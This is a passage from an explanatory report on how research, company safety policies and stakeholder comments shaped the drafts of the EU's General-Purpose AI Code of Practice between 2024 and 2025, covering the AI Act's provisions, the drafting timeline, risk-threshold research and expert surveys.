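# How research and outside comment shaped the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, 2024–2025

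## What is the Code of Practice, and how was it drafted?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary document that sets out how developers of large AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote it between September 2024 and July 2025, at the European Commission's invitation. About 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and elsewhere could comment on three drafts. The Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025 in three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two concern providers of general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks and be built into other firms' products. The safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

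Under that chapter, those companies should test their models for dangerous capabilities, decide in advance how much risk they will accept and, in some circumstances, let outsiders evaluate the model. Researchers were still arguing about how to do these things when the drafting began. The experts therefore had to turn open questions into rules that a company could follow and a regulator could check, while hundreds of people sent them advice. It is hard to establish which of those people, and which papers, influenced the text, partly because of how the Commission organised the work.

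### What the AI Act asks of model developers

Article 53 of the Act sets duties for every provider of a general-purpose model. A provider is the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that providers must document technical information about the model from 2 August 2025. They must also give information about the model to firms that build on it, keep a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Providers of models under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the models carry systemic risk.

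Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk. The legal definition of systemic risk, printed beside the article in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, covers risks specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Such a risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The definition puts fundamental rights on a par with public security, which suggests a broad list of risks, but the tie to high-impact capabilities suggests a short one.

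Article 51 determines which models fall into this class, mostly by size. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are elementary arithmetic steps. The Commission can change this threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that it adopts itself (provision reproduced by the Future of Life Institute). The European Commission's *General FAQ* sets the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model at all at 10^23 operations, a hundredth of that figure. In *From Code to Compliance*, a brief for the think tank interface, Soder and Prović (2025) estimated that about 33 models were above the higher threshold in July 2025, while the Code's drafters expected it to bind 5 to 15 providers at any one time. They call this discrepancy notable. Some of it arises because the first figure counts models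 and the second counts companies, which can each own several models.

Article 55 requires these companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks "at Union level", including the sources of those risks, to track and report serious incidents, and to secure the model against theft and attack. They must also evaluate the model with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" (Springlex, *Article 55*, 2024) and carry out adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

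The phrase about the state of the art makes the law depend on research. Parliament and the member states required the use of the best available methods but left others to determine what those methods were. The experts who drafted the Code openly acknowledged that this was unsettled, describing the search for the most effective ways of understanding and ensuring model safety as "an evolving challenge" in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

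*Article 56* leaves the missing detail to codes of practice. A code should identify the type and nature of the systemic risks and set out measures and procedures for assessing and managing them, in proportion to their severity and probability. It should contain commitments or measures and, "as appropriate", key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for checking that a company has kept its promises. The AI Office, the Commission unit in charge, has to take international approaches into account. Participants have unequal standing, since the AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate in the drawing-up" of a code, whereas civil society, academia and independent experts "may support the process".

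### Why a code, and with what legal force

The detail of a broad European product rule usually comes from a harmonised standard, a technical specification that European standards bodies such as CEN and CENELEC draw up at the Commission's request. Soder and Prović explain that this option was unavailable because standards can take years and the duties on general-purpose models were to apply from August 2025. The Commission had not requested a standard for these duties. The third draft therefore describes the Code as a possible bridge until a harmonised standard exists.

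Codes of practice were added to the Act late, during the closed final negotiations. Neither the Parliament nor the Council of member states had included them in its own version of the law. They apparently descend from a November 2023 paper in which France, Germany and Italy argued for self-regulation of the largest models through codes of conduct. The final law set a deadline of 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It also gave companies a reason to cooperate, because the Commission could write common rules itself if no adequate code existed by 2 August 2025. Under the law the Commission "may" do so, although its call for participants said that it "will" (European Commission, 2024).

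The finished Code has limited legal effect, and no provider has to sign it. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that Meta refused. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories can cite their adherence to the Code when they have to show that they comply with the Act. But adherence "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance", so the Commission can still find that a signatory has broken the law even if it follows every measure. The drafters put this wording in the third draft and kept it, nearly unchanged, in the final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

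Under *Article 55*, complying with a harmonised standard gives a provider a "presumption of conformity" for the duties the standard covers, so the authority must start by assuming that the provider complies. Signing the Code gives no such presumption, although AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* mistakenly claims that it does. Providers that neither follow a standard nor adhere to an approved code must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess.

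The Code matters more in practice than its voluntary status implies. Soder and Prović expect providers that choose their own way of complying with the Act to face closer scrutiny, and they regard the Code as the practical route for most companies. They also see it as a sign of how the Commission will interpret the Act. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover under the Act, and when setting a fine it may count commitments the company has carried out under the Code in its favour. Companies therefore had good reason to contest individual sentences in the Code.

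Before the Code could take legal effect, the AI Office and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, had to assess whether it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. This requirement came from the version of Article 56 in force during the drafting, which the Future of Life Institute preserves. The Commission could then also "approve" the Code and give it general validity across the Union. The Office and the Board published their assessment on 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, and found the Code adequate. An amending law in force since 27 July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), changed the procedure. The Commission now assesses codes itself, "taking utmost account" of the Board's opinion, and can no longer grant general validity. The law did not change Article 55, which still refers to an "approved" code although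 Article 56 no longer describes an act of approval.

### Who wrote the text

The AI Office ran the process. It wrote the questions for the opening consultation, checked who was eligible to take part, chose the experts, gave them legal advice and published each draft. The AI Board had a smaller role, since its steering group on general-purpose models did not exist until the end of 2024, when the drafting was well under way.

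Participants met in a plenary and in four working groups, and could join as many groups as they liked. Working Group 1 dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three dealt with systemic risk, with Working Group 2 covering risk assessment, Working Group 3 technical measures against risk, and Working Group 4 governance, meaning how a company organises responsibility for risk internally.

At the head of each group stood chairs and vice-chairs, 13 people in all, whom the third draft lists by name.

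| Working group | Chairs | Vice-chairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert | Rishi Bommasani, Céline Castets-Renard |
| 2. Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald | Marta Ziosi, Alexander Zacherl |
| 3. Technical risk mitigation | Yoshua Bengio | Daniel Privitera, Nitarshan Rajkumar |
| 4. Governance risk mitigation | Marietje Schaake | Anka Reuel, Markus Anderljung |

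The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs for their expertise and independence, which included having no financial interests in the matter. It also considered gender and geographic balance. It did not pay them. Most had a background in computer science or AI governance, and only those responsible for copyright were lawyers. More than half worked at institutions outside the EU, including Stanford, Oxford, Cambridge and universities in Montréal and Ottawa. The nine chairs and vice-chairs of Working Groups 2, 3 and 4 wrote the rules on systemic risk.

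The European Commission had described the chairs' task as "synthesising submissions", but they also wrote all three drafts and the final text, under their own names. No rule required them to seek consensus or hold a vote, whereas a committee that drafts a European standard has to seek agreement among its members. The chairs could keep a measure that most commenters disliked, or drop one that most wanted. Their choices were still limited, because the Code would be of little use unless companies signed it and the AI Office and the Board judged it adequate. Within those limits, a piece of research mattered to the Code if a handful of people, many of whom worked in the field themselves, found it persuasive.

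Each chair signed a confidentiality declaration that forbids them to disclose details of the drafting until 10 July 2030 without the AI Office's written approval, so they cannot readily say what persuaded them. Until then, anyone tracing a study's influence has to work mainly from the drafts, the published submissions and the dates.

### The calendar

The dates show what the chairs could have read before each draft. The intervals in the table are in calendar days.

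| Date | Step | Interval | Written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | Public consultation and registration of participants open | | |
| 25 August 2024 | Registration closes | 26 days to register | |
| 18 September 2024 | Consultation closes | 50 days to respond | 427 |
| 30 September 2024 | Kick-off plenary | | |
| 23 October 2024 | First workshop for providers | | |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft | 57 days after the consultation closed | |
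| 28 November 2024 | Comments on the first draft due | 14 days to comment | 354 |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft | 21 days to redraft | |
| 15 January 2025 | Comments on the second draft due | 27 days to comment | 336 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft | 55 days to redraft | |
| 30 March 2025 | Comments on the third draft due | 19 days to comment | |
| 2 May 2025 | Legal deadline for the Code, missed | | |
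| 10 July 2025 | Final text | 102 days to redraft | |

The counts of replies come from the chairs' opening statement to the third draft, so they exclude replies to that draft. The number of participants is less certain. The European Commission's *The kick-off Plenary for the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reports nearly 1,000 attendees at the opening meeting, while Marcelin and Apraxine, citing the Commission, give nearly 1,400 participants for the first round of drafting. The first figure may count attendance and the second registrations. With either figure, the number of written replies to each draft was at most about a third of the number of participants, though a single reply could represent a whole organisation.

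Participants had slightly under 14 days to comment on the first draft, from 14 November, when they received it, to noon on 28 November. The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) gives that closing date and lists working group meetings from 18 to 21 November and a plenary on 22 November. An academic group could not have run new experiments in that time, so it could send only what it already had.

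The window for the second draft was almost twice as long, but it ran across Christmas and New Year, and the text had grown from 36 pages to 66. The working groups discussed this draft in the week of 13 January, according to the timeline in the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and written comments were due that Wednesday. Anyone who waited to hear the chairs explain the draft had at most a couple of days to comment. The chairs discussed the draft with providers at a workshop a week later.

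The time the chairs had for each draft varied even more. After the first comment window closed, they had three weeks to read 354 submissions and write a new draft. If they had spent all three weeks reading, weekends included, they would have had to read about 17 submissions a day. They also had meetings in those weeks, including one at the European Parliament on 11 December. For the third draft, they had 55 days and 336 submissions, or about six a day.

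The chairs had 102 days between the last comments and the final text, mostly because the Code was late. The Commission's call of July 2024 had foreseen a finished Code in April 2025, and by November 2024 the expected date was May. Had the chairs met the legal deadline of 2 May, they would have had 33 days. The final text appeared ten weeks after that deadline, so the longest stretch of rewriting came after the last public draft.

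### How research could reach the chairs

The opening consultation was the earliest and most open way to contribute to the Code. It covered transparency and copyright, the classification, assessment and mitigation of systemic risks, and how to review the Code later. All stakeholders could respond, whether or not they meant to take part in the drafting. The chairs based the first draft on the 427 submissions and on the October workshop with providers, so a paper that someone attached or summarised in September 2024 could influence the Code's structure before a draft existed.

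After that, only registered participants and official observers could comment in writing, through surveys on the three drafts. Registration had closed on 25 August 2024, five weeks before the kick-off. Academics had to show relevant expertise but did not need to be based in the EU, while civil society organisations needed a presence there. Under the published rules, a researcher who first heard of the Code in October had to find a registered participant to pass on their work, or publish it and hope that one of the chairs would see it.

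Only a few people could speak at the working-group meetings, which were held online with several hundred participants. According to the notice *First Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, the organisers invited "a balanced set of stakeholders" to make verbal remarks. Everyone else could put questions to the chairs or respond in what the notice calls interactive ways. Speaking for a few minutes can draw attention to a study, but it is a poor way to explain the study's method.

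Unlike the other participants, providers had their own workshops with the chairs. According to the European Commission's *First workshop for general-purpose AI model providers* (2024), the chairs led the discussion with guiding questions, for instance about what the companies had written in the consultation, and everyone spoke under Chatham House rules. These rules allow people to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it. The AI Office drew up high-level minutes for the plenary. Research also entered the drafting through these workshops, because the large AI companies run many of the evaluations that the Code deals with and know which tests they can do before a release. Of the routes into the Code, this one left the least evidence for attributing a change to a particular company or study.

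Public bodies could also give input. The AI Office invited agencies "from all over the world" that work on assessing and mitigating the risks of general-purpose models to attend the plenary as observers, who could also send written comments. Under the chairs' drafting principles, the Code should take account of standards and metrics from AI safety institutes, the government bodies that several countries have set up to test advanced models. Members of the European Parliament and member-state officials on the AI Board met the chairs between drafts, mostly to raise political rather than technical concerns.

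The last route was the chairs' own reading, which required no submission. In the opening statement to the third draft, the chairs write that they "continue to be informed by the evolving literature on AI governance", along with international approaches, industry practice and the experience of providers and participants. Several of them had helped to write that literature. Their reading may have been the most important channel for research, but outsiders can hardly trace it, because a chair who changed a definition after reading a preprint left no public record of the connection. A study's absence from the published submissions therefore does not show that the chairs ignored it.

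### Four grades of evidence

Given these routes, a claim that a piece of research shaped the Code can rest on four kinds of support, listed here from strongest to weakest.

1. The chairs name the work in the text. A draft may cite a framework, a report or a standard, or tell companies to use it. This proves that the chairs knew the source and wanted readers to connect it with the rule. It falls a little short of proving that the rule would have looked different without it, because authors also cite works that support a view they already held.

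2. The chairs explain the change. After individual measures the third draft prints a "Summary of changes from the second draft", and such a change note may give the reason for a new requirement or a deletion. This is direct testimony about motive, from the people who made the decision, at the time they made it. Its weakness is vagueness: a note that refers to stakeholder feedback can establish that comments mattered without revealing whose comments, or what research stood behind them.

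3. The wording matches a dated submission. Suppose that a research group sent in a proposal between two drafts, that the earlier draft lacks the idea, and that the later draft has it in similar words. Influence is then a reasonable inference, and a stronger one the more unusual the wording is. Two other explanations need ruling out. The group and the chairs may have borrowed from the same source, such as a company's published safety policy, or a dozen other commenters may have asked for the same thing.

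4. Only the timing fits. The study came out before the draft, it deals with the same subject, and the draft moves in the direction that the study recommends. A great many papers meet this test, since research on AI evaluation was appearing every week and much of it pointed the same way. Dates are more useful for excluding influence than for proving it: a result that nobody outside the laboratory had seen by 11 March 2025 cannot explain a sentence in the third draft. Where nothing but timing connects a study to the Code, the most that anyone can claim is that it could have had an effect.

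## What research did the first draft start from?

The chairs began work in October 2024 and had a draft by 14 November. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has 22 measures, of which Measures 6 to 22 concern systemic risk. The chairs called it "light in detail". They wanted agreement on structure and principles before filling in the rest, and they had not had time to work out detailed proposals. They planned a hierarchy of measures, sub-measures and KPIs, but the systemic-risk measures had no KPIs yet.

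The draft's 14 footnotes all refer to law, mostly to articles and recitals of the AI Act, and none cites a study. In their opening statement the chairs credit "the evolving literature on AI Governance" without naming any of it. In the conclusion they name three international documents: the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, the Bletchley Declaration from the UK's 2023 summit on AI safety, and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Any argument that another source influenced the draft has to rest on comparing its wording and date with the draft's.

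### What the draft contained

Measure 6 is a taxonomy of systemic risks. Companies would have to treat six things as systemic risks: offensive cyber capabilities, help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of control over powerful autonomous models, the automation of AI research, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and large-scale illegal discrimination. (The chairs later removed discrimination from the mandatory list.) A company could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance. The taxonomy also lists attributes of a risk, such as whether anyone intends the harm and how fast it develops. It lists sources of risk too, including what a model can do, what it tends to do, and conditions around it such as its access to tools.

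Measure 7 introduces the Safety and Security Framework, a document setting out how a company will manage these risks. The company would first identify the risks relevant to its model, then map the pathways by which the model could cause them and estimate the probability of each. It would then sort dangerous capabilities and other sources of risk into "tiers of severity", with at least one tier marking the point where the risk would be intolerable without safeguards. The company would assign safeguards to the tiers and write down in advance when it would stop developing a model or withdraw it. The chairs describe this logic as "if-then" in their drafting principles, meaning that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place.

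Measure 10 covers evidence. Some of it requires no access to the model: literature reviews, analysis of competitors' projects, forecasts of trends in computing power, and participatory methods involving civil society and academia. The rest comes from "best-in-class evaluations", such as question sets, benchmarks, adversarial testing, human uplift studies and "model organisms". Human uplift studies measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Model organisms are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. Companies had to run these evaluations with "high scientific rigour" and with enough fine-tuning, prompting and added tools (known as elicitation) to bring out everything the model can do.

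The chairs left rigour undefined in the first draft and asked participants how to put it into practice and what the gold standard was. The chairs gave their own detailed answer only in the third draft. They included similar boxes of open questions throughout the systemic-risk part, asking what makes a risk systemic and who is an appropriate outside evaluator, given "the current immaturity of the industry". They also asked what the tiers of severity should be and whether "a nascent standard or a consensus" was forming. In *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, written for the Washington think tank CSIS, Laura Caroli singles out the question about tiers. She points out that aviation and energy have widely accepted levels of intolerable risk, while frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems) has none. She expected whatever the chairs chose to influence later standards.

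### What kind of answer the form invited

Participants replied through an online form from the European Commission. They could give each measure and sub-measure one of four ratings, from "should be removed in its entirety" to "close to where it needs to be". They could then explain the rating, suggest improvements and answer the question "What KPI would you add". In the systemic-risk part, the form limited most of these answers to 500 characters, or roughly 80 words. The limit was 2,000 characters for transparency and copyright, and for a few general questions at the end of each systemic-risk block. Each organisation could send one form, with supporting documents of up to five pages, and the Commission warned that it would disregard links.

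This format suited the chairs, who had to sort hundreds of replies measure by measure, and participants with a concrete proposal such as a number, a replacement clause or a KPI. It was much less suitable for arguing that a measure rested on a mistaken premise. A research group with a long paper had to condense it into five pages or a series of very short answers, because the chairs would not follow a link to the original. The Commission also promised to keep the answers confidential, so outsiders can compare the later drafts only with the replies that participants chose to publish.

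### The Seoul commitments

On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, has the full text as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The companies promised to publish a safety framework for severe risks before the next summit, in France. Much of the first draft follows the same plan.

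| Subject | Seoul commitments | First draft of the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | Thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable" | A tier at which risk "would be considered intolerable absent appropriate safeguards" (9.3) |
| Safeguards | Measures that keep risk within the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights | Measures that keep risk below an intolerable level, including security for unreleased weights (12) |
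| Stopping | No development or deployment if safeguards cannot keep risk below the thresholds | Conditions under which development and deployment "will not proceed" (14.1) |
| Responsibility | Roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources | Responsibility and resources at executive and board level (15) |
| Publication | Openness, unless publishing would make the danger greater or "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit" | Openness, with the same exception for commercial information in the same words (22) |

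Twelve words of the exception for commercial information are identical in the draft and the commitments, which is hard to explain except by copying. The chairs also name the commitments as an input, so the evidence of borrowing is stronger here than anywhere else in the draft.

The commitments, however, are a political document and only indirectly research. The chairs had little choice about using them. Article 56 of the Act required them to take international approaches into account, and the EU had signed two statements at the same summit, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). In one of these, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, governments agreed for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, as the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* reports.

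The chairs added supervision. A company that signed in Seoul decides for itself whether it has kept its commitments. Under the first draft, it would give the AI Office its framework, submit a report on each model before making the decision the report supports, and review each year whether the framework was adequate and whether the company had followed it. That difference may help explain why Meta refused to sign the Code a year after accepting similar commitments in Seoul.

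### The companies' own frameworks

The idea of a published safety framework came from the companies and from the British government. Before its summit in November 2023, the government encouraged frontier AI developers to publish their safety policies (*Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, 2023). By mid-2024, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework all defined dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards that each level required.

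METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared the three company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It found that all three include evaluations designed to elicit a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. They also set conditions for halting development or deployment, and express an intention to explore oversight by boards or outsiders. The first draft has each of these elements, but most of them are also in the Seoul commitments, so the chairs could have taken those from there rather than from the company policies.

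Under Sub-Measure 11.2, companies are to collect evidence at regular milestones during training, such as "every four-fold increase in effective compute", meaning computing power adjusted for better algorithms. The Seoul text has no such figure, but Anthropic committed in its 2023 policy to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute. Although the chairs don't name any company's policy, they say they reviewed "existing best practices", and the shared number makes it likely that Anthropic's policy was among them.

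The companies had written these policies for themselves, and critics doubted their quality even then. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, welcomed the Seoul agreement but complained that hardly anyone checked what the company documents required or whether the companies complied. Its author judged OpenAI's framework "insufficient" and Google DeepMind's "weak and unambitious". A later assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), graded the frameworks of twelve companies, and the median score was about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice found among its peers would still score only 54%. The graders found many commitments too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them.

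The company policies could give the chairs an outline, but much less help in deciding how strict the rules should be. The draft has thresholds, tests and stopping conditions, but it also has open questions about where to set the thresholds and what makes a test good enough.

### The interim scientific report

Yoshua Bengio, the chair of Working Group 3, also led the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a research review that governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. Its interim version came out in May 2024, four months before the consultation closed. The chairs do not name the report in the draft.

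The two texts do share some vocabulary. The interim report has sections on "cyber offence", "dual use science risks" and "loss of control". The draft's list uses "cyber offence" and "loss of control" as headings and describes the weapons category as "dual-use science risks". That phrase is the most distinctive of the three, since people who write about weapons risks more often refer to chemical or biological threats.

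The draft's list of risks may have come from the AI Act rather than the scientific report. Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, already mentions chemical and biological risks, offensive cyber capabilities, problems of control, discrimination and disinformation. CSIS also traces the elements of the taxonomy to that recital. Without the report, the chairs would probably have listed much the same risks, though perhaps under other names. The only signs that the report influenced the draft more deeply, such as on the duty to gather several kinds of evidence, are the timing and Bengio's work on both documents.

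### How a risk threshold can set a capability threshold

For the tiers, the chairs could draw on *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), which sets out how a company or regulator might decide how much risk is too much. Markus Anderljung became a vice-chair of Working Group 4 a few months later. All three authors worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation.

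They define a level of risk as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A *risk threshold* is a limit on that combination. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. A *capability threshold* is a limit on what a model can do before a company has to add safeguards. A company might decide that it must add safeguards once its model can give instructions for acquiring a biological weapon. The Act's threshold of 10^25 operations is cruder than either, and the authors would use it only as a first filter to find the models that need a closer look.

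Risk thresholds deal directly with harm, which is what society cares about. But nobody can yet estimate the risks from advanced AI reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from and the worst events are rare by nature. The relevant knowledge is also divided between companies, which know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about attackers and society's weak points. Capability tests are considerably more dependable, but capability is only a stand-in for risk. A dangerous ability may cause little harm if nobody willing to misuse it has access to the model, or if defences are good. The authors observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm and ignored how likely this was. A company that does this can set one threshold too strictly and another too loosely without noticing.

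Their solution uses the two kinds of threshold in sequence:

1. The company, or preferably a regulator, decides what level of risk is acceptable.
2. The company builds a risk model, a map of the pathways that lead from a model's capabilities, together with other factors, to harm.
3. It uses the map to find the level of capability at which the risk would exceed the limit unless it added safeguards. That level becomes the capability threshold, and the company tests its models against it.

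As a hypothetical example, suppose a company accepts that its model may raise the yearly probability of a biological attack by at most 0.01 percentage points, and guesses that the chance of a capable group attempting such an attack with the model's help is 1% a year. The model may then raise the group's chance of success by at most one percentage point, because 1% of 1% is 0.01%. The company would set its capability threshold at the point where its tests suggest the model gives more help than that. But if the true chance of an attempt is 10%, the model may raise the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points, so the error in the company's guess has made the permitted increase ten times too large.

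For this reason, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They say companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now and give risk estimates more weight if the estimates improve. They also address the worry that a company under a strict limit will understate its risks. Their remedies include checks by the regulator, outside assessors, and splitting an estimate into parts, so that one group judges how likely attackers are to acquire a pathogen and another judges how likely they are to release it.

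A harder objection is that the first step requires someone to decide how much a life is worth and how to weigh harms against scientific benefits. Other industries have no agreed answer. The yearly likelihood that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in a hundred billion. The authors reply that companies already make these judgments whenever they release a model, but don't state them.

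### Did the threshold paper influence the draft?

Measure 9 of the draft follows much the same order as the paper's method. Companies identify pathways to harm and estimate their probability, connect dangerous capabilities to those pathways, and sort the capabilities into tiers, including one defined by an intolerable level of risk. This is close to using a risk threshold to set a capability threshold. Measure 12 requires companies to have safeguards that keep risk below an intolerable level and to describe how they will reduce it further. Koessler and colleagues describe the same two-part arrangement in other industries, where risk above one limit is unacceptable and risk in a band below it must be "as low as reasonably practicable".

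The wording is also similar in the draft's list of sources of risk, which includes "the number, capacity, and willingness of bad actors", followed by society's vulnerability. The paper has "the number, capacity, and willingness of malicious actors", followed by society's preparedness. The same three nouns in the same order are unlikely to be a coincidence. But the paper cites earlier work at that point, including a 2023 paper with Anderljung as lead author, so the phrase may already have been in use.

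This is reasonable evidence that the chairs drew on the threshold literature, but weaker evidence that this paper changed a rule. The idea of an intolerable level of risk had appeared a month earlier in the Seoul commitments, which the paper quotes, and the Act itself defines risk by probability and severity. The chairs also departed from the paper on an important point. The paper describes regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set risk thresholds, but under the first draft each company would define its own tiers, including the intolerable one.

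### The chairs as authors of the research

Bengio and Anderljung did not need to submit their work to the consultation because they were helping to write the text. This could have been an advantage or a problem, depending partly on the alternative.

The chairs had about six weeks to turn the consultation replies into a structure for rules that no regulator had written before. People new to the subject would have spent much of that time learning basic concepts such as capability thresholds. According to CSIS, the AI Office first intended to work in private, then opened up the process and appointed independent experts as a concession to public and political pressure. On that account, the realistic alternative to chairs with published views was a text written privately by officials, perhaps with the large companies closely involved. Caroli expected such prominent researchers to give the Code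 influence beyond Europe.

Critics can point out that most of the chairs worked outside the EU, and that the nine who dealt with systemic risk included no lawyers, although systemic risk can include harm to fundamental rights. In their opening statement to the draft, the chairs address these points only indirectly, by citing the selection criteria, which include geographical diversity but not a mix of disciplines.

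The choice of discipline matters because threshold research has its own assumptions, which Koessler and colleagues acknowledge. They write that risk thresholds draw most strongly on the principle of utility, which concerns outcomes and general welfare more than individual liberties. They concede that harms such as discrimination are harder to measure and need new metrics before anyone can set thresholds for them. They also note that critics say the term "frontier AI" promotes a particular worldview. A lawyer who works on discrimination would usually begin by asking whether a practice is lawful, and would find it odd to ask how much of it is tolerable. It is therefore easier for a Code organised around thresholds to address biological weapons than biased decisions, even if both are on the list and the chairs aren't biased against either subject.

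The first draft is some evidence against the charge of a closed research community. It lists large-scale discrimination and names civil society and academia as possible partners in gathering evidence and in open-ended testing. Participation was also broad. According to CSIS, individual experts and academics made up more than two-thirds of those at the opening plenary, while industry accounted for 21% and model providers for 4%. But participants had no vote on the text, and Caroli suspected that the frankest exchanges would take place in the separate workshops for providers. If so, the companies may have mattered more than any group of researchers.

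Given the shared vocabulary and structure, the framework that other contributions had to fit probably came from the chairs' own field. It is less clear that the chairs rejected a better one. To show that, a critic would need to identify a developed alternative, such as one built on fundamental-rights assessments, that someone submitted by 18 September 2024 and the chairs set aside.

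## What could new research change in the five weeks before the second draft?

The AI Office published the second draft on 19 December 2024, 35 days after the first. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) keeps the first draft's structure and adds detail. Seventeen measures on systemic risk became 19 commitments, many of them divided into several measures, and the text almost doubled in length. Some deadlines became tighter. CSIS's *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (2025) notes that companies would now review their Safety and Security Framework every six months instead of annually. The chairs also divided the risks into those every company had to assess and a longer list it only had to consider.

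Many respondents had asked what terms such as "scientific rigour" meant. The chairs defined a rigorous evaluation as one whose results are true of the test itself and give some indication of the model's behaviour elsewhere. Other researchers must also be able to reproduce it and run it on their own systems. An evaluation was "state of the art" if most AI safety researchers would count its method among the best indicators available. A company's duties therefore depended on what those researchers thought, but the chairs didn't say how to find that out. In the third draft, they moved this definition to a glossary and tied it to industry consensus and guidance from the AI Office.

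### What could get in

The two-week comment window left no time for new experiments, but a good argument or research that was finished or nearly finished could still influence the second draft.

The second draft includes notes explaining many of its changes, and they show that an argument could get a requirement removed. The first draft required the safety report that a company sends to the AI Office to match the one it uses for its own decisions. Some respondents objected that legal departments might then insist on approving research into systemic risks before staff could begin it, and the chairs removed the requirement. A respondent could write such an objection in an afternoon and fit it into the form's 500 characters.

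In these weeks, research most clearly changed the rule on theft of model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Respondents had asked for more concrete safeguards, and the chairs chose the SL3 benchmark from RAND, a US research institute. SL3 describes protection against well-resourced attackers who do not work for a state. Because RAND had already defined and named this level, the chairs could adopt it in a single line. They also named the interim scientific report that Bengio led as one of four international documents they checked for recognition of a risk. In the first draft, the only sign of that report was shared vocabulary.

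The chairs warned participants not to read too much into the second draft. They had concentrated on clarifying and adding detail, might still drop feedback they had included, and might not yet have reached the passages that were unchanged. If a proposal was missing from the draft, that is therefore poor evidence that the chairs had rejected it.

### A survey that was ready on the day of the first draft

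One well-timed study is dated 14 November 2024, the day the first draft came out. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts which safeguards would reduce the kinds of systemic risk that the AI Act mentions. They wrote that the codes of practice should draw on such research.

The researchers collected possible measures from academic papers, company policies and government documents. In June 2024 they tested a list of 37 on 15 people at a workshop in California, then cut it to 27. The experts in the main survey worked on AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, weapons risks, or discrimination and bias. They rated how far they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four risks: disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear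 risks, and harmful bias. They could also mark a measure as technically infeasible, give their reasons, and choose the ten measures they would combine.

At least 91% of the experts considered each measure technically feasible, and majorities thought a wide range of them would work. Eight measures stood out, both for agreement across all four risks and for how often the experts put them in their top ten. The table gives the lowest and highest level of agreement among the four risks, and the nearest equivalent in the next two drafts.

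| Measure | Agreement | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% | Serious incidents, to the AI Office; near misses voluntary | Serious incidents, to the AI Office |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 70–86% | Required | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | 66–75% | Reporting channels and protection under EU law | No retaliation; yearly notice of an AI Office mailbox, if there is one |
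| Outside assessment of how the company tests | 63–83% | Encouraged | No commitment of its own |
| Third-party audit before deployment | 62–87% | Required in some cases | Required unless the model counts as sufficiently safe |
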